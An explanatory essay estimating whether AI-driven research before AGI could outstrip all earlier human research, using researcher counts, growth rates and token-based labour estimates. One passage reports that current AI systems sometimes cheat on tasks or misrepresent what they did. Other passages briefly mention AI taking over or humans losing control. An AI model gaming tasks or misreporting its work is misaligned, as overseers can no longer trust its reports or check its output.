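# Could AI-accelerated research before AGI exceed all earlier human research?

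## What the claim says and what it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of research, most visibly in AI research itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code, run experiments and draft papers inside the companies that build them. Several of those companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that matches skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. The pre-AGI period began in the early 2020s, when AI systems first became useful to researchers, and ends when AGI arrives.

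The claim is that the world will do more research in the pre-AGI period than it did in all of history before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If that rate had always held (a simplification), the total amount of research ever done would double about every 18 years, and human researchers would fulfil the claim without AI by about 2040, provided AGI had not arrived first. The claim is surprising only if AGI comes sooner than that and AI systems do most of the extra work.

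### Input or output, and in which field

"More research" can mean more input or more output. Input is the labour and computing that go into research. Labour is usually measured in researcher-years. A researcher-year is one full-time human researcher working for one year, or about 2,000 hours. AI labour can be measured in the same unit, as the number of human researcher-years it would take to replace it. Output is the knowledge or improvement that research produces.

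Input is easier to count than output, but also much easier to inflate. A million AI systems that all rediscover the same result add a great deal of input and almost no output. Even without such duplication, output grows more slowly than input. In the growth model of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that decade. The input version of the claim could therefore come true long before the output version does.

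The claim also changes with the field, which may be all of science, AI R&D alone (the research and engineering that produce better AI systems), or alignment research alone. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment in this sense is separate from competence and from good morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned system could try to do what its user wants and be too stupid to succeed, or could faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. *Cyborgism*, an essay on using language models to speed up alignment work, says this research also brings more powerful autonomous systems closer. Alignment and capabilities research overlap in practice, because making a model a better assistant for alignment researchers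 usually makes it a better assistant for everyone else.

Whether AI could exceed all earlier human research depends heavily on the field. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay on whether early AI systems could solve the safety problems of later ones, describes a thought experiment in which developers run 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. It concludes that within months these could do far more research than the alignment field has done to date. The emulations would supply 100,000 researcher-years per year, far more than the research staff of the leading AI companies, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts in the thousands. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts roughly ten million working researchers worldwide, so the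 same emulations would add only about 1 per cent to the research workforce across all of science.

### How a language model comes to do research

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Further training gets it to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. On its own, it only produces text. Developers surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, so that it can do work. When the model writes a command to search the literature, open a file or run a program, the scaffold carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next command. A system that runs in this loop for minutes or hours is called an agent.

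Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a training recipe lets a small model learn faster. An AI agent reads the relevant papers and the existing code, edits the training script, launches one run with the change and one without, notices that the second run crashed, fixes the bug, compares the results and writes a report. None of this requires a body or a laboratory, which is one reason AI research is an earlier candidate for automation than much of biology.

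Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that current systems can handle tasks such as reading data and launching experiments, and that engineers and researchers are delegating larger and larger parts of their work. He says that anyone who delegates needs to be confident that the worker is skilled and will act as intended without supervision. There is better evidence that AI systems have the skill than that they will act as intended. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. An hour of AI work that a human must then check or redo contributes less than an hour of research, and may even slow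 the research down.

AI-accelerated research needs computing power (compute) both to run the trained models that act as researchers, which is called inference, and to run their experiments. Both uses draw on much the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute left to test their ideas. Outside computing, research by AI is more often limited by laboratory equipment, patients for clinical trials or time.

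### Why the definition of AGI decides so much

Suppose AGI meant only AI that can do all research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar milestone called parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can and their total effort equals that of human researchers. The paper estimates that AI research effort will be growing at least 25-fold a year at that point if current trends hold. With growth that fast, AI would do nearly all of its pre-AGI research just before AGI arrives.

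If AI research effort multiplies by *g* each year and equals human effort at parity, then all AI research up to parity amounts to 1/ln(*g*) years of human research at its current rate. At 25-fold growth, that is 0.3 years, or less than four months. If we assume for simplicity that human research has grown at a constant 4 per cent a year, all earlier human research amounts to 1/ln(1.04), or about 25 years at the current rate. So if AGI arrives at parity, AI systems will have done about one-eightieth as much research as humans had.

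If AGI arrives *t* years after parity, the AI total becomes *g*^*t*/ln(*g*), which rises quickly with *t*. The table gives this total for 25-fold growth and for five-fold growth, the paper's conservative case for the decade after parity.

| AGI arrives | AI total at 25-fold growth (years of current human research) | AI total at five-fold growth (years of current human research) |
|---|---|---|
| At research parity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
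| One year later | 8 | 3 |
| Two years later | 190 | 16 |
| Three years later | 4,900 | 78 |

The total passes 25 about 16 months after parity in the faster case and about 28 months after it in the slower one. These figures cover only input and assume smooth growth, but real progress will be uneven, with systems doing some research tasks in enormous volume while still failing at others. Even if the growth rate is off by a good deal, most of the labour comes after AI can do research, so the claim holds only if AGI arrives a year or more after that point.

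If AGI requires matching humans at essentially all cognitive work, AI could well become capable of research before it reaches AGI. Chan and colleagues expect that AI R&D may be automated before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, promises a large competitive advantage and happens inside companies with unmatched data on their own workflows. An essay published by OpenAI argues that AI need not match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous. A system could do a great deal of excellent research and still fall short of AGI because it is poor at, say, managing a difficult client for a year.

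But automated AI research, which would supply the labour the claim needs, would probably also close the remaining gaps faster, leaving less time before AGI to use that labour. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that help with AI research produce three to five years of progress in under one, which could carry the field from near AGI to far beyond it in a few months. In that case, the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the third. This seems to be the hardest problem for the all-science version of the claim. It is milder for the alignment version, which needs much less labour.

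The claim is less plausible under looser definitions of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Research is a small part of economically valuable work, so AI could meet this definition while still being mediocre at research.

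Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and guessed that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and judged that Astra met one or two points of a ten-point definition (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI (Business Standard), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments,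 but the organisation that runs the test said this did not prove AGI (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

If Brockman and Huang are right, the pre-AGI period is over and the claim is false, because a few years of still largely human research cannot exceed all earlier research. The period continues under the stricter standard, which requires AGI to match skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. GPT-6 does not meet that standard, since Chan and colleagues note that it fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete.

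### Where the idea comes from

The claim about all of science has no canonical source. It grew out of an older idea that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That explosion starts after AI has overtaken people, so Good's argument doesn't cover the years before then.

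A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, places the start of the acceleration earlier. Researchers delegate a few tasks to current models, which makes the next generation easier to build. That generation takes over more tasks, and the field speeds up with each round. Research might therefore be moving very fast before any single system is superintelligent. The post leaves open how much of the acceleration happens before AI can handle all AI research, though its author expects human obsolescence soon after full automation.

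One argument for a longer run-up is technical. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and imitation alone levels off at roughly human performance. To go far beyond that, a model needs something more, such as training on tasks where a computer can check success, or much more time to think about each problem. Research offers fewer such checks than programming does, and teams of humans and AI systems might outperform fully automated ones for some time. On this view, several years of transformative change could pass before far-superhuman systems exist, including a late stage in which human–AI teams do research many times more efficiently than people do now. The argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code. It also concerns the time until far-superhuman AI, so some of those years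 could come after AGI.

Writers on alignment came closest to the claim because they had a practical reason to care about the order of events. *Cyborgism* sets the goal of extracting as much useful cognitive work as possible before humans lose control to autonomous AI. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* raises the possibility of using AI to "vastly increase the amount of labor" on alignment before AI is both able and motivated to take over. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, since collapsed, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The thought experiment with 10,000 emulated researchers, also from this literature, does make the comparison with all earlier work, but only for one small field and with systems that already compete with top human researchers, which many people would call AGI.

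### The four quantities

Whether the claim holds comes down to an inequality:

*c* × *A* × *T* > *H*

*H* is all the research that people did before the early 2020s. *A* is the AI labour available in an average year of the pre-AGI period, in researcher-years. *T* is the length of that period in years. *c* is how much research AI labour produces, relative to the same amount of human labour. For the input version, *c* is 1 by definition. For the output version, it is probably well below 1, because AI workers duplicate each other's efforts, wait for experiments and make mistakes that someone has to find.

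Each quantity depends on the field. *H* is small for alignment because the field is young and few people have worked in it. It is enormous for science as a whole, where much of the work also needs equipment that AI labour cannot replace.

*A* and *T* also depend on each other. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* compares AGI in 2027 with AGI in 2035 or 2045 and counts eight to eighteen extra years of progress in science, philosophy and mathematics, possibly with AI assistance. Those years would make *T* much higher. But if AGI takes until 2045, the most likely reason is that AI systems stayed poor at AI research for a long time, in which case *A* would have been low for most of that period.

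## How much research humans have done so far

Nobody has recorded how many hours people have spent on research since antiquity, so any estimate of *H*, the human total in the inequality, has to be inferred from the current number of researchers and how fast that number has grown.

### Today's researchers

The most complete count of researchers comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its latest figures, published in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, show 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that makes roughly 12 million researchers. The total number grew by 4.4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2023.

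"Full-time equivalent" means the hours a person spends on research and development, divided by the hours in a normal working year. A lecturer who spends half their working time on research counts as half a researcher, so the unit is very close to a researcher-year. According to Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025), the surveys cover companies and public bodies, and fields from engineering and medicine to the humanities and the arts.

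UNESCO seems to have revised its researcher counts upwards by about a tenth. Its older counts were 7.8 million for 2013, cited in *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021), and 8.8 million for 2018, cited in Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8m* (2021). Going from 8.8 million to 12 million in five years would take growth of more than 6 per cent a year, but the reported rate is 4.4 per cent. At that rate, the new figures imply about 9.7 million researchers in 2018. The revision therefore probably accounts for more than a quarter of the apparent increase since 2018.

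The count is also less precise than its four digits suggest. The World Bank's *Goal 9* page notes that many developing countries don't run the surveys regularly and that some leave out the business sector. Statisticians fill the gaps in the world total by interpolating or extrapolating from other years. An error of one or two million in either direction would not be surprising.

### From a yearly count to a total

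Suppose research has always grown at the same rate *g*. The total of all past research then grows at that rate too, so in one year it rises by *g* × *H*. But the only thing that adds to the total in that year is the year's own research, *N*. So *g* × *H* = *N*, and

*H* = *N* / *g*

With 9 million researchers and 4 per cent annual growth, *H* is 225 million researcher-years, or 25 years of work at the present pace. The newer figures, 12 million and 4.4 per cent, give about 270 million researcher-years, or 23 years.

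The estimate of total past research is fairly sensitive to the workforce's growth rate. With 12 million researchers today, the total is 400 million researcher-years if the workforce grew at 3 per cent a year and 240 million if it grew at 5 per cent. Faster growth means less past research because a workforce that grew faster to its present size must have been smaller in earlier decades.

Growth has not been constant, but the total depends mostly on the average growth rate since about 1970, because most research is recent. At 4.4 per cent a year, half of all research up to 2023 took place in the last 16 years and almost 90 per cent in the last 50. Extrapolating backwards at that rate gives about 60,000 researchers in 1900, against an estimate of 50,000 for the end of the nineteenth century. The agreement is surprisingly close for an eight-year trend extended over more than a century, and is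 partly luck.

### Other measures of growth

Publication counts provide a check independent of UNESCO's surveys. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four large databases of scholarly publications, with records going back to 1665, and fitted growth curves to the cumulative number of publications. They found average growth of 4.10 per cent a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years.

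Separate growth rates for different periods fitted the data much better than a single rate did. The literature grew by 2.87 per cent a year up to the end of the Napoleonic wars, by 5.62 per cent during the industrial revolution and by 3.78 per cent from 1881 to 1952 (a period that included two world wars and two depressions), and has grown by 5.08 per cent a year since then. In *Big Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) give a faster rate, with the literature doubling every 12 years.

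Earlier UNESCO reports suggest the opposite. CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work* gives a 21 per cent rise in the number of researchers between 2007 and 2013, and the 2018 count was 13.7 per cent above the 2014 count. Both increases equal a little over 3 per cent a year. The table applies each growth rate to the same 12 million researchers.

| Measure | Growth per year | Earlier total, in years of present work | Implied *H* (million researcher-years) |
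|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2007–2013 | 3.2% | 31 | 370 |
| Researchers, 2014–2018 | 3.3% | 31 | 370 |
| Publications, since the 17th century | 4.1% | 24 | 290 |
| Researchers, 2015–2023 | 4.4% | 23 | 270 |
| R&D spending after inflation, 2015–2023 | 4.9% | 20 | 250 |
| Publications, since 1952 | 5.1% | 20 | 240 |
| Literature doubling every 12 years | 5.9% | 17 | 200 |

The rates for researchers are the most direct, but they cover only the last two decades. The post-1952 publication rate covers the decades that contribute most to the sum, but it measures papers rather than researchers.

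Paper counts are a reasonable stand-in for research labour only if the average researcher publishes about as much now as in the past. Bornmann and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 40,000 scientists which found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individual publication rates have not risen since 1900 and have mostly declined. The growth in papers therefore seems to come mainly from having more researchers, though AI writing tools may since have weakened that link. Paper counts also miss secret work, such as the large amount of research done during the Second World War, when publication dipped.

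Humans seem most likely to have done between 240 and 300 million researcher-years of research so far, though 200 to 400 million is plausible. The calculations below use 270 million.

### Who counts as a researcher

These totals depend on a modern definition of research. Ayan and colleagues point out that anyone counting researchers has to decide which training, degrees, disciplines, employers and outputs qualify. Most of those categories make little sense for the distant past.

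The calculation leaves only about 1.4 million researcher-years for everything before 1900. That may be about right if research means setting out to discover something new and recording the findings, but it is far too low if research includes the work of every scholastic commentator, court astronomer, amateur naturalist and farmer who bred a better crop. Adding 20,000 full-time scholars for each of 2,000 years would raise *H* by 40 million, or about 15 per cent, and adding 100,000 a year would raise it by 200 million, or about 75 per cent. The definition of research matters more here than any error in the UNESCO surveys.

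Some researcher-years also produce far more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. It gives the example of a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. A million researcher-years of mediocre AI labour could likewise produce less than a few thousand from the best people in a field.

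If the claim is about research output, past research should count for more than the labour that went into it suggests, because discoveries were probably easier to make when fewer people had looked for them. Falling standards would also give past research more weight, but perhaps only modestly. In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend imagines that two-thirds of published findings were replicable in 1900 and only one-third are now. He estimates that the number of papers doubled about seven times over the twentieth century, so halving their quality would offset only one of those doublings.

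### Price's remark and the doubling time

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price wrote in 1963 that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive then. The claim opens his book, now in print as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*.

Price thought that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. If a scientist lives for 45 years after starting out, the number doubles three times in that period. The scientists who started more than 45 years ago, and have since died, therefore make up one-eighth of all scientists who have ever lived. The other seven-eighths, about 88 per cent, are alive.

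Gastfriend checked whether the remark still held half a century later. He found that the number of PhDs awarded in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and China had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. If people get a PhD at 27 and die at 80, that growth means 90 per cent of all scientists who had ever lived were still alive. His data are thin because he had to extrapolate back from 1999 for most of the countries, and he ignored everyone before 1900. His result supports long, fairly steady growth, but we can't tell from it whether the total so far is 200 million researcher-years or 400 million.

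Under steady growth, Price's remark is true at every date, in 1800 as much as in 1963. Price concluded that a young scientist could expect, by the end of a career, to have seen most of the scientific work ever done. At 4.4 per cent growth, someone who started in 1978 and retired at the end of 2022 would have lived through about six times as much research as had been done before 1978.

So it is not unusual for a long enough period to contain more research than all of earlier history. At 4.4 per cent growth, the doubling time falls from 18 years to 16. If the pre-AGI period began in 2023, human researchers alone would double the total by 2039. The table shows how much research AI would have to add to double the total if AGI came sooner.

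| AGI arrives at the start of | Humans add (million researcher-years) | AI must add (million researcher-years) | AI labour needed in an average year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 66 | 208 | 42 |
| 2030 | 96 | 177 | 25 |
| 2033 | 147 | 126 | 13 |
| 2039 | 271 | 2 | 0.1 |

If AGI arrives in 2030, AI labour would have to average about twice the human research workforce of 2023. If AI has to match the earlier total by itself, as the inequality requires, the average rises to 39 million researcher-years a year. AI labour was small in the first of these years, so most of it would have to come in the later years.

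The last row assumes that human research keeps growing at its recent pace, which it can't do forever. Price made fun of the idea in the same book, calculating that if science grew another hundredfold there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted by Today in Science History). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that population growth, now around 1 per cent a year and declining, ultimately limits the supply of researchers.

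But one more doubling is far less than a hundredfold increase. Most of the recent growth came from a rising share of people going into research. That share is still only 0.15 per cent worldwide, compared with 0.44 per cent in Europe and Northern America, according to the UN Statistics Division, so there is room for another 16 years of growth if governments and companies keep paying for it.

### The totals for AI and alignment research

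The same rule gives totals for smaller fields, but the inputs are much less reliable. UNESCO's six broad fields do not separate AI from the rest of science and engineering, and alignment is too small to show up in such surveys. The headcounts and growth rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the scale, except those in the first row. The last column uses the 10,000 fast emulations from the earlier thought experiment, which supply 100,000 researcher-years per year.

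| Field | Researchers in 2023 | Growth per year | Total before 2023 (researcher-years) | Time humans need to match it | Time the emulations need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 12 million | 4.4% | 270 million | 16 years | 2,700 years |
| AI research | 300,000 | 15% | 2 million | 5 years | 20 years |
| AI research at the leading companies | 2,000 | 30% | 7,000 | Under 3 years | Under a month |
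| Alignment research | 500 | 25% | 2,000 | About 3 years | A week |

The estimate of 2 million researcher-years for AI research could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With the same 300,000 researchers, the total would be 3 million if the field had grown by 10 per cent a year and 1 million if it had grown by 30 per cent. Either figure is about 1 per cent or less of the total for all research. The estimate also leaves out the mathematics, statistics and chip design that AI depends on, so 2 million researcher-years of AI research alone would not have been enough to build today's systems from nothing.

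The row for the leading companies starts from Chan and colleagues' estimate that these companies now employ thousands of research staff, scaled back to 2023. It is the relevant comparison for whether AI could outdo the companies' own researchers. But much of the research these companies use came from universities and from companies that no longer lead.

Even if 500 people had worked full-time on alignment in each of the 20 years before 2023, which they did not, the total would be 10,000 researcher-years. The emulations would pass that in five or six weeks. The total for science as a whole is more than 100,000 times larger on these assumptions, so no plausible correction to the headcount would bring alignment close to it.

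The claim is easier to satisfy, but less interesting, in a field where humans have done little research. If alignment research by humans has grown by 25 per cent a year since the start of 2023, their work since then passed the field's earlier total in early 2026, whatever AI contributed, and would reach ten times that total by late 2033. For alignment, it is more informative to compare AI labour with the work human researchers would do over the same years anyway.

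## How much research labour AI systems could supply

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. CNA's *The rise of the AI ‘token economy’* gives the examples of "dog", which may be a single token, and "thunderstorm", which a model splits into several. Tokens allow a rough comparison between a model's work and a person's. Dividing the number of tokens a model can produce by the number a person thinks in a year gives the years of human thought the model could supply.

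One estimate of the speed of human thought is 380 words a minute. English text averages about 1.33 tokens a word, so this is equivalent to about 505 tokens a minute. Someone who thought day and night for a year would produce 266 million tokens. A researcher-year of 2,000 hours comes to 61 million.

### From GPT-3 to a model of 2030

The number of tokens a developer can produce depends on its chips. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as producing one. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore have produced about 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of non-stop human thought.

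This number grows with the amount of training data. A forecast published in 2023, which allowed for a shortage of new text to train on, put it at 1.8 million years of work for a leading model in 2030, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. The forecast is conservative in one way, because a determined developer could perhaps get ten times as much labour by buying or renting more chips.

These years include nights and weekends, so each has 8,760 hours, 4.38 times as many as a researcher-year. The 1.8 million non-stop years therefore equal about 7.9 million researcher-years, with a range of 1.8 million to 44 million. The world's 12 million researchers would need about eight months to do 7.9 million researcher-years of work.

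The time the model would need depends on how many chips the developer has. If the training run lasted 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies of the model at human speed, supplying 6.6 million researcher-years a year. The forecast is also that each copy would think about five times as fast as a person, with a range from half as fast to 20 times as fast. In its example, 1.8 million of these faster copies finish the whole 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, which would take six times as many chips as running the 1.5 million copies at human speed.

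Developers could also, in theory, make each copy another 25 times faster, or 125 times as fast as a person, if they let total output fall to a fifth. A copy at that speed would do an eight-hour day's thinking in about four minutes. The extra speed would help with problems that one mind has to work through in order, where a million slower copies would be little use.

A million copies running at human speed for one day would do about 2,700 years of non-stop work. The table compares that with what human workforces do on an average day, using headcounts from around 2023. The AI companies have grown a lot since then.

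| Workforce | Years of non-stop work per day |
|---|---|
| All PhD students | Just over 8,000 |
| A million AI copies at human speed | 2,700 |
| US Department of Defense | Nearly 2,000 |
| Amazon | 900 |
| All mathematicians | Just over 400 |
| All AI researchers | Nearly 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 |

The million copies would do a third as much work as all PhD students, but more than ten times as much as all AI researchers and about a thousand times as much as the three AI companies together. In the faster scenario, doing the 1.8 million non-stop years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, which is more than the world's 30 million or so software engineers and close to the whole German labour force.

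The forecast gives three reasons why this labour would be less useful than it sounds. First, a model may be better than any human at programming and still fail at things people find easy. Second, experiments take time and computing power however quickly the model thinks. Third, models can work on their own for only so long. In 2023, they got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and the forecast's guess was that by 2030 they would manage several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or steer them.

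The guess about autonomy now looks too cautious, because Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems already complete AI R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days. The other two limits still apply, and token counts don't reflect them.

### Counting tokens per task

The calculation so far treats one token from a model as equal to one token of human thought, which is clearly wrong for some tasks. A model can translate a page using far fewer tokens than a human translator would, but may use a million tokens on a bug that takes a programmer an hour to fix. A better method is to measure how many tokens models use on tasks that take humans a known amount of time.

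In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in two ways how many human workers OpenAI's models could equal. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day by combining an estimate based on the company's chips with one based on ChatGPT's message volume. At the speed of human thought, an eight-hour working day is about 240,000 tokens, so the models would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that took people about an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the models would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

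Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. It also mentions an older approach, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. With a common estimate for the brain, this gives OpenAI about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of the median. Neither figure accounts for how good the workers would be at research.

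Chan and colleagues used the task method in September 2026 to estimate how many AI researchers a single leading developer could run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models had produced an average of about 500,000 tokens per run, in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by this average gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, a range of 2 million to 200 million, and claim only "at least millions" in the main text.

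An AI researcher of this kind does a day's work 365 days a year, while a human who works 2,000 hours a year does 250 days' work. Twenty million such AI researchers would therefore supply 29 million researcher-years a year, and would match all earlier human research in a little over nine years without any growth. This would take 11 months at the top of the range and 92 years at the bottom.

The estimate is for a future in which AI systems do AI research as well as top human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. The cost could easily be higher, because developers often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by choosing the best of several attempts. The first AI systems at that level may therefore use far more tokens per day of work than today's models do. The figure of 500,000 tokens also measures how much the models wrote during a run, whether or not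 the result was worth a day of a researcher's time.

Both estimates are also based on a company using all its inference chips for one job, leaving none for its customers. A company might do that for a few weeks if it thought it was close to a breakthrough, but its revenue depends on those chips. If it used 10 per cent of them for research, Chan and colleagues' central estimate would fall to 2 million researchers, which is still hundreds of times the research staff of a leading AI company.

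### The argument for 25-fold growth

The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends less on how many AI researchers there are at first than on how fast their number grows. It multiplies two trends:

- **Inference efficiency.** GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022. By early 2025, a better and faster model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or about tenfold a year.
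- **Inference compute.** The stock of computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

If models of a given ability come to need a tenth as much computing power to run, and developers have 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on, developers can run 25 times as many copies. The paper's claim that AI cognitive labour is growing "more than 500x faster" than human labour compares growth rates (2,400 per cent a year against about 4 per cent), not amounts of work.

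The paper considers 25-fold annual growth an underestimate, because developers can use the same gains to run smarter models instead of more copies, and would presumably do so only when it helps more. Better use of trained models, for instance through tools and improved prompting, might triple growth to 75-fold a year. But the paper expects some of the trends to slow. Over the next decade, it allows for another 10,000-fold increase in the computing power of the largest training runs and a 1,000-fold improvement in training algorithms, which together amount to about fivefold growth a year.

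The 25-fold rate applies from parity, the point at which AI systems do as much research as all humans. Before parity, developers can also run 25 times as many copies each year, but most of the copies can't do most of a researcher's job. If a thousand assistants can write code but can't tell which experiments are worth running, 25,000 of them still can't do the work of a research group.

Parity may also come very close in time to AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines AGI as performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a higher bar than matching skilled humans, but it leaves out physical work. AI systems that did half of the world's research thinking might well meet this definition, in which case much of the 25-fold growth would come after AGI.

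#### Is the rate right?

Evidence so far supports the tenfold fall in price. According to a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of five- to tenfold a year. Rates for individual tasks vary much more. Chan and colleagues cite price drops of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

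But *The Price of Progress* attributes only part of the fall in token prices to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and economic forces such as competition. Competition that cuts a seller's profit margin makes tokens cheaper without letting anyone run more copies on the same chips. Better hardware does allow more copies, but the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes it, so multiplying 10 by 2.5 counts some of the growth twice. If software contributed only a threefold gain each year, the AI workforce would grow 7.5-fold a year, still more than a hundred times the growth rate of human research.

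Another objection is that the comparison includes yearly improvements in AI systems' hardware and software but not improvements in human researchers' tools. The objection is fair, but it hardly changes the result. If better tools made each human researcher 10 per cent more productive every year, human research effort would grow by about 15 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the two trends depend on each other. If algorithms stop improving, investors will have less reason to pay for more chips, so both trends could slow at once. If efficiency grew threefold and computing power 1.5-fold, the number of copies would grow only 4.5-fold. Many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. Sceptics in 2025 thought this might already be happening to AI, because GPT-4.5, a large and expensive OpenAI model, was only modestly better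 than its predecessors and the company soon planned to withdraw it from its developer service.

Defenders of the argument accept that the trends must end at some point, but they reply that training compute has already grown about a hundred-million-fold since researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the trend itself shows no sign of stopping soon. When one source of progress fades, another may take over, as longer reasoning did when larger training runs began to disappoint. Prices have kept falling since that exchange, which supports the defenders' case but doesn't establish that the trends will last until parity and then for another year or two, as the claim requires.

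Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. At that rate, 270 million researcher-years would cost between $540 billion and $5.4 trillion. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two more years, the cost would be $3 billion to $32 billion. Debugging alone would not produce all of science. But if AI systems could do research as well as they debug code, and enough chips existed to run them, governments and companies could afford to match the whole human total.

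#### A worked example

If AI systems supply 7.9 million researcher-years in year one, as in the forecast for 2030, and that supply grows 25-fold each year, they would supply 198 million in year two and 4.9 billion in year three. If growth is smooth within each year, the running total would pass 225 million, the lower figure for all earlier human research, in the second week of year three, and 270 million, the higher figure, about a month into that year.

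In this example, the AI workforce overtakes the world's 12 million researchers about nine months into the first year, and the total passes 270 million about 16 months later, as in the earlier calculation for 25-fold growth.

### What today's token counts imply

We can test the token method on current AI use, since companies and governments now publish how many tokens AI systems process. One quadrillion tokens (10^15) is equivalent to about 3.8 million years of non-stop human thought, or 16.5 million researcher-years.

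Google processes more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*, the company's annual developer event. That would equal 630 million researcher-years of work a year, more than twice as much as humans have done in all of history. China's AI systems processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to a Chinese state research institute's study reported in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). That would equal 3 billion researcher-years a year, or 11 times the human total.

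The conversion from tokens to research labour must be badly wrong for tokens of this kind, because it implies that AI-accelerated research exceeded all earlier human research some time ago, and nobody believes that.

Most of the tokens have nothing to do with research. Google's figure covers all its products, including the AI summaries that 2.5 billion people see in its search engine every month. An analyst in Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) notes that making a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mainly measure computing effort and that token consumption has grown faster than actual use.

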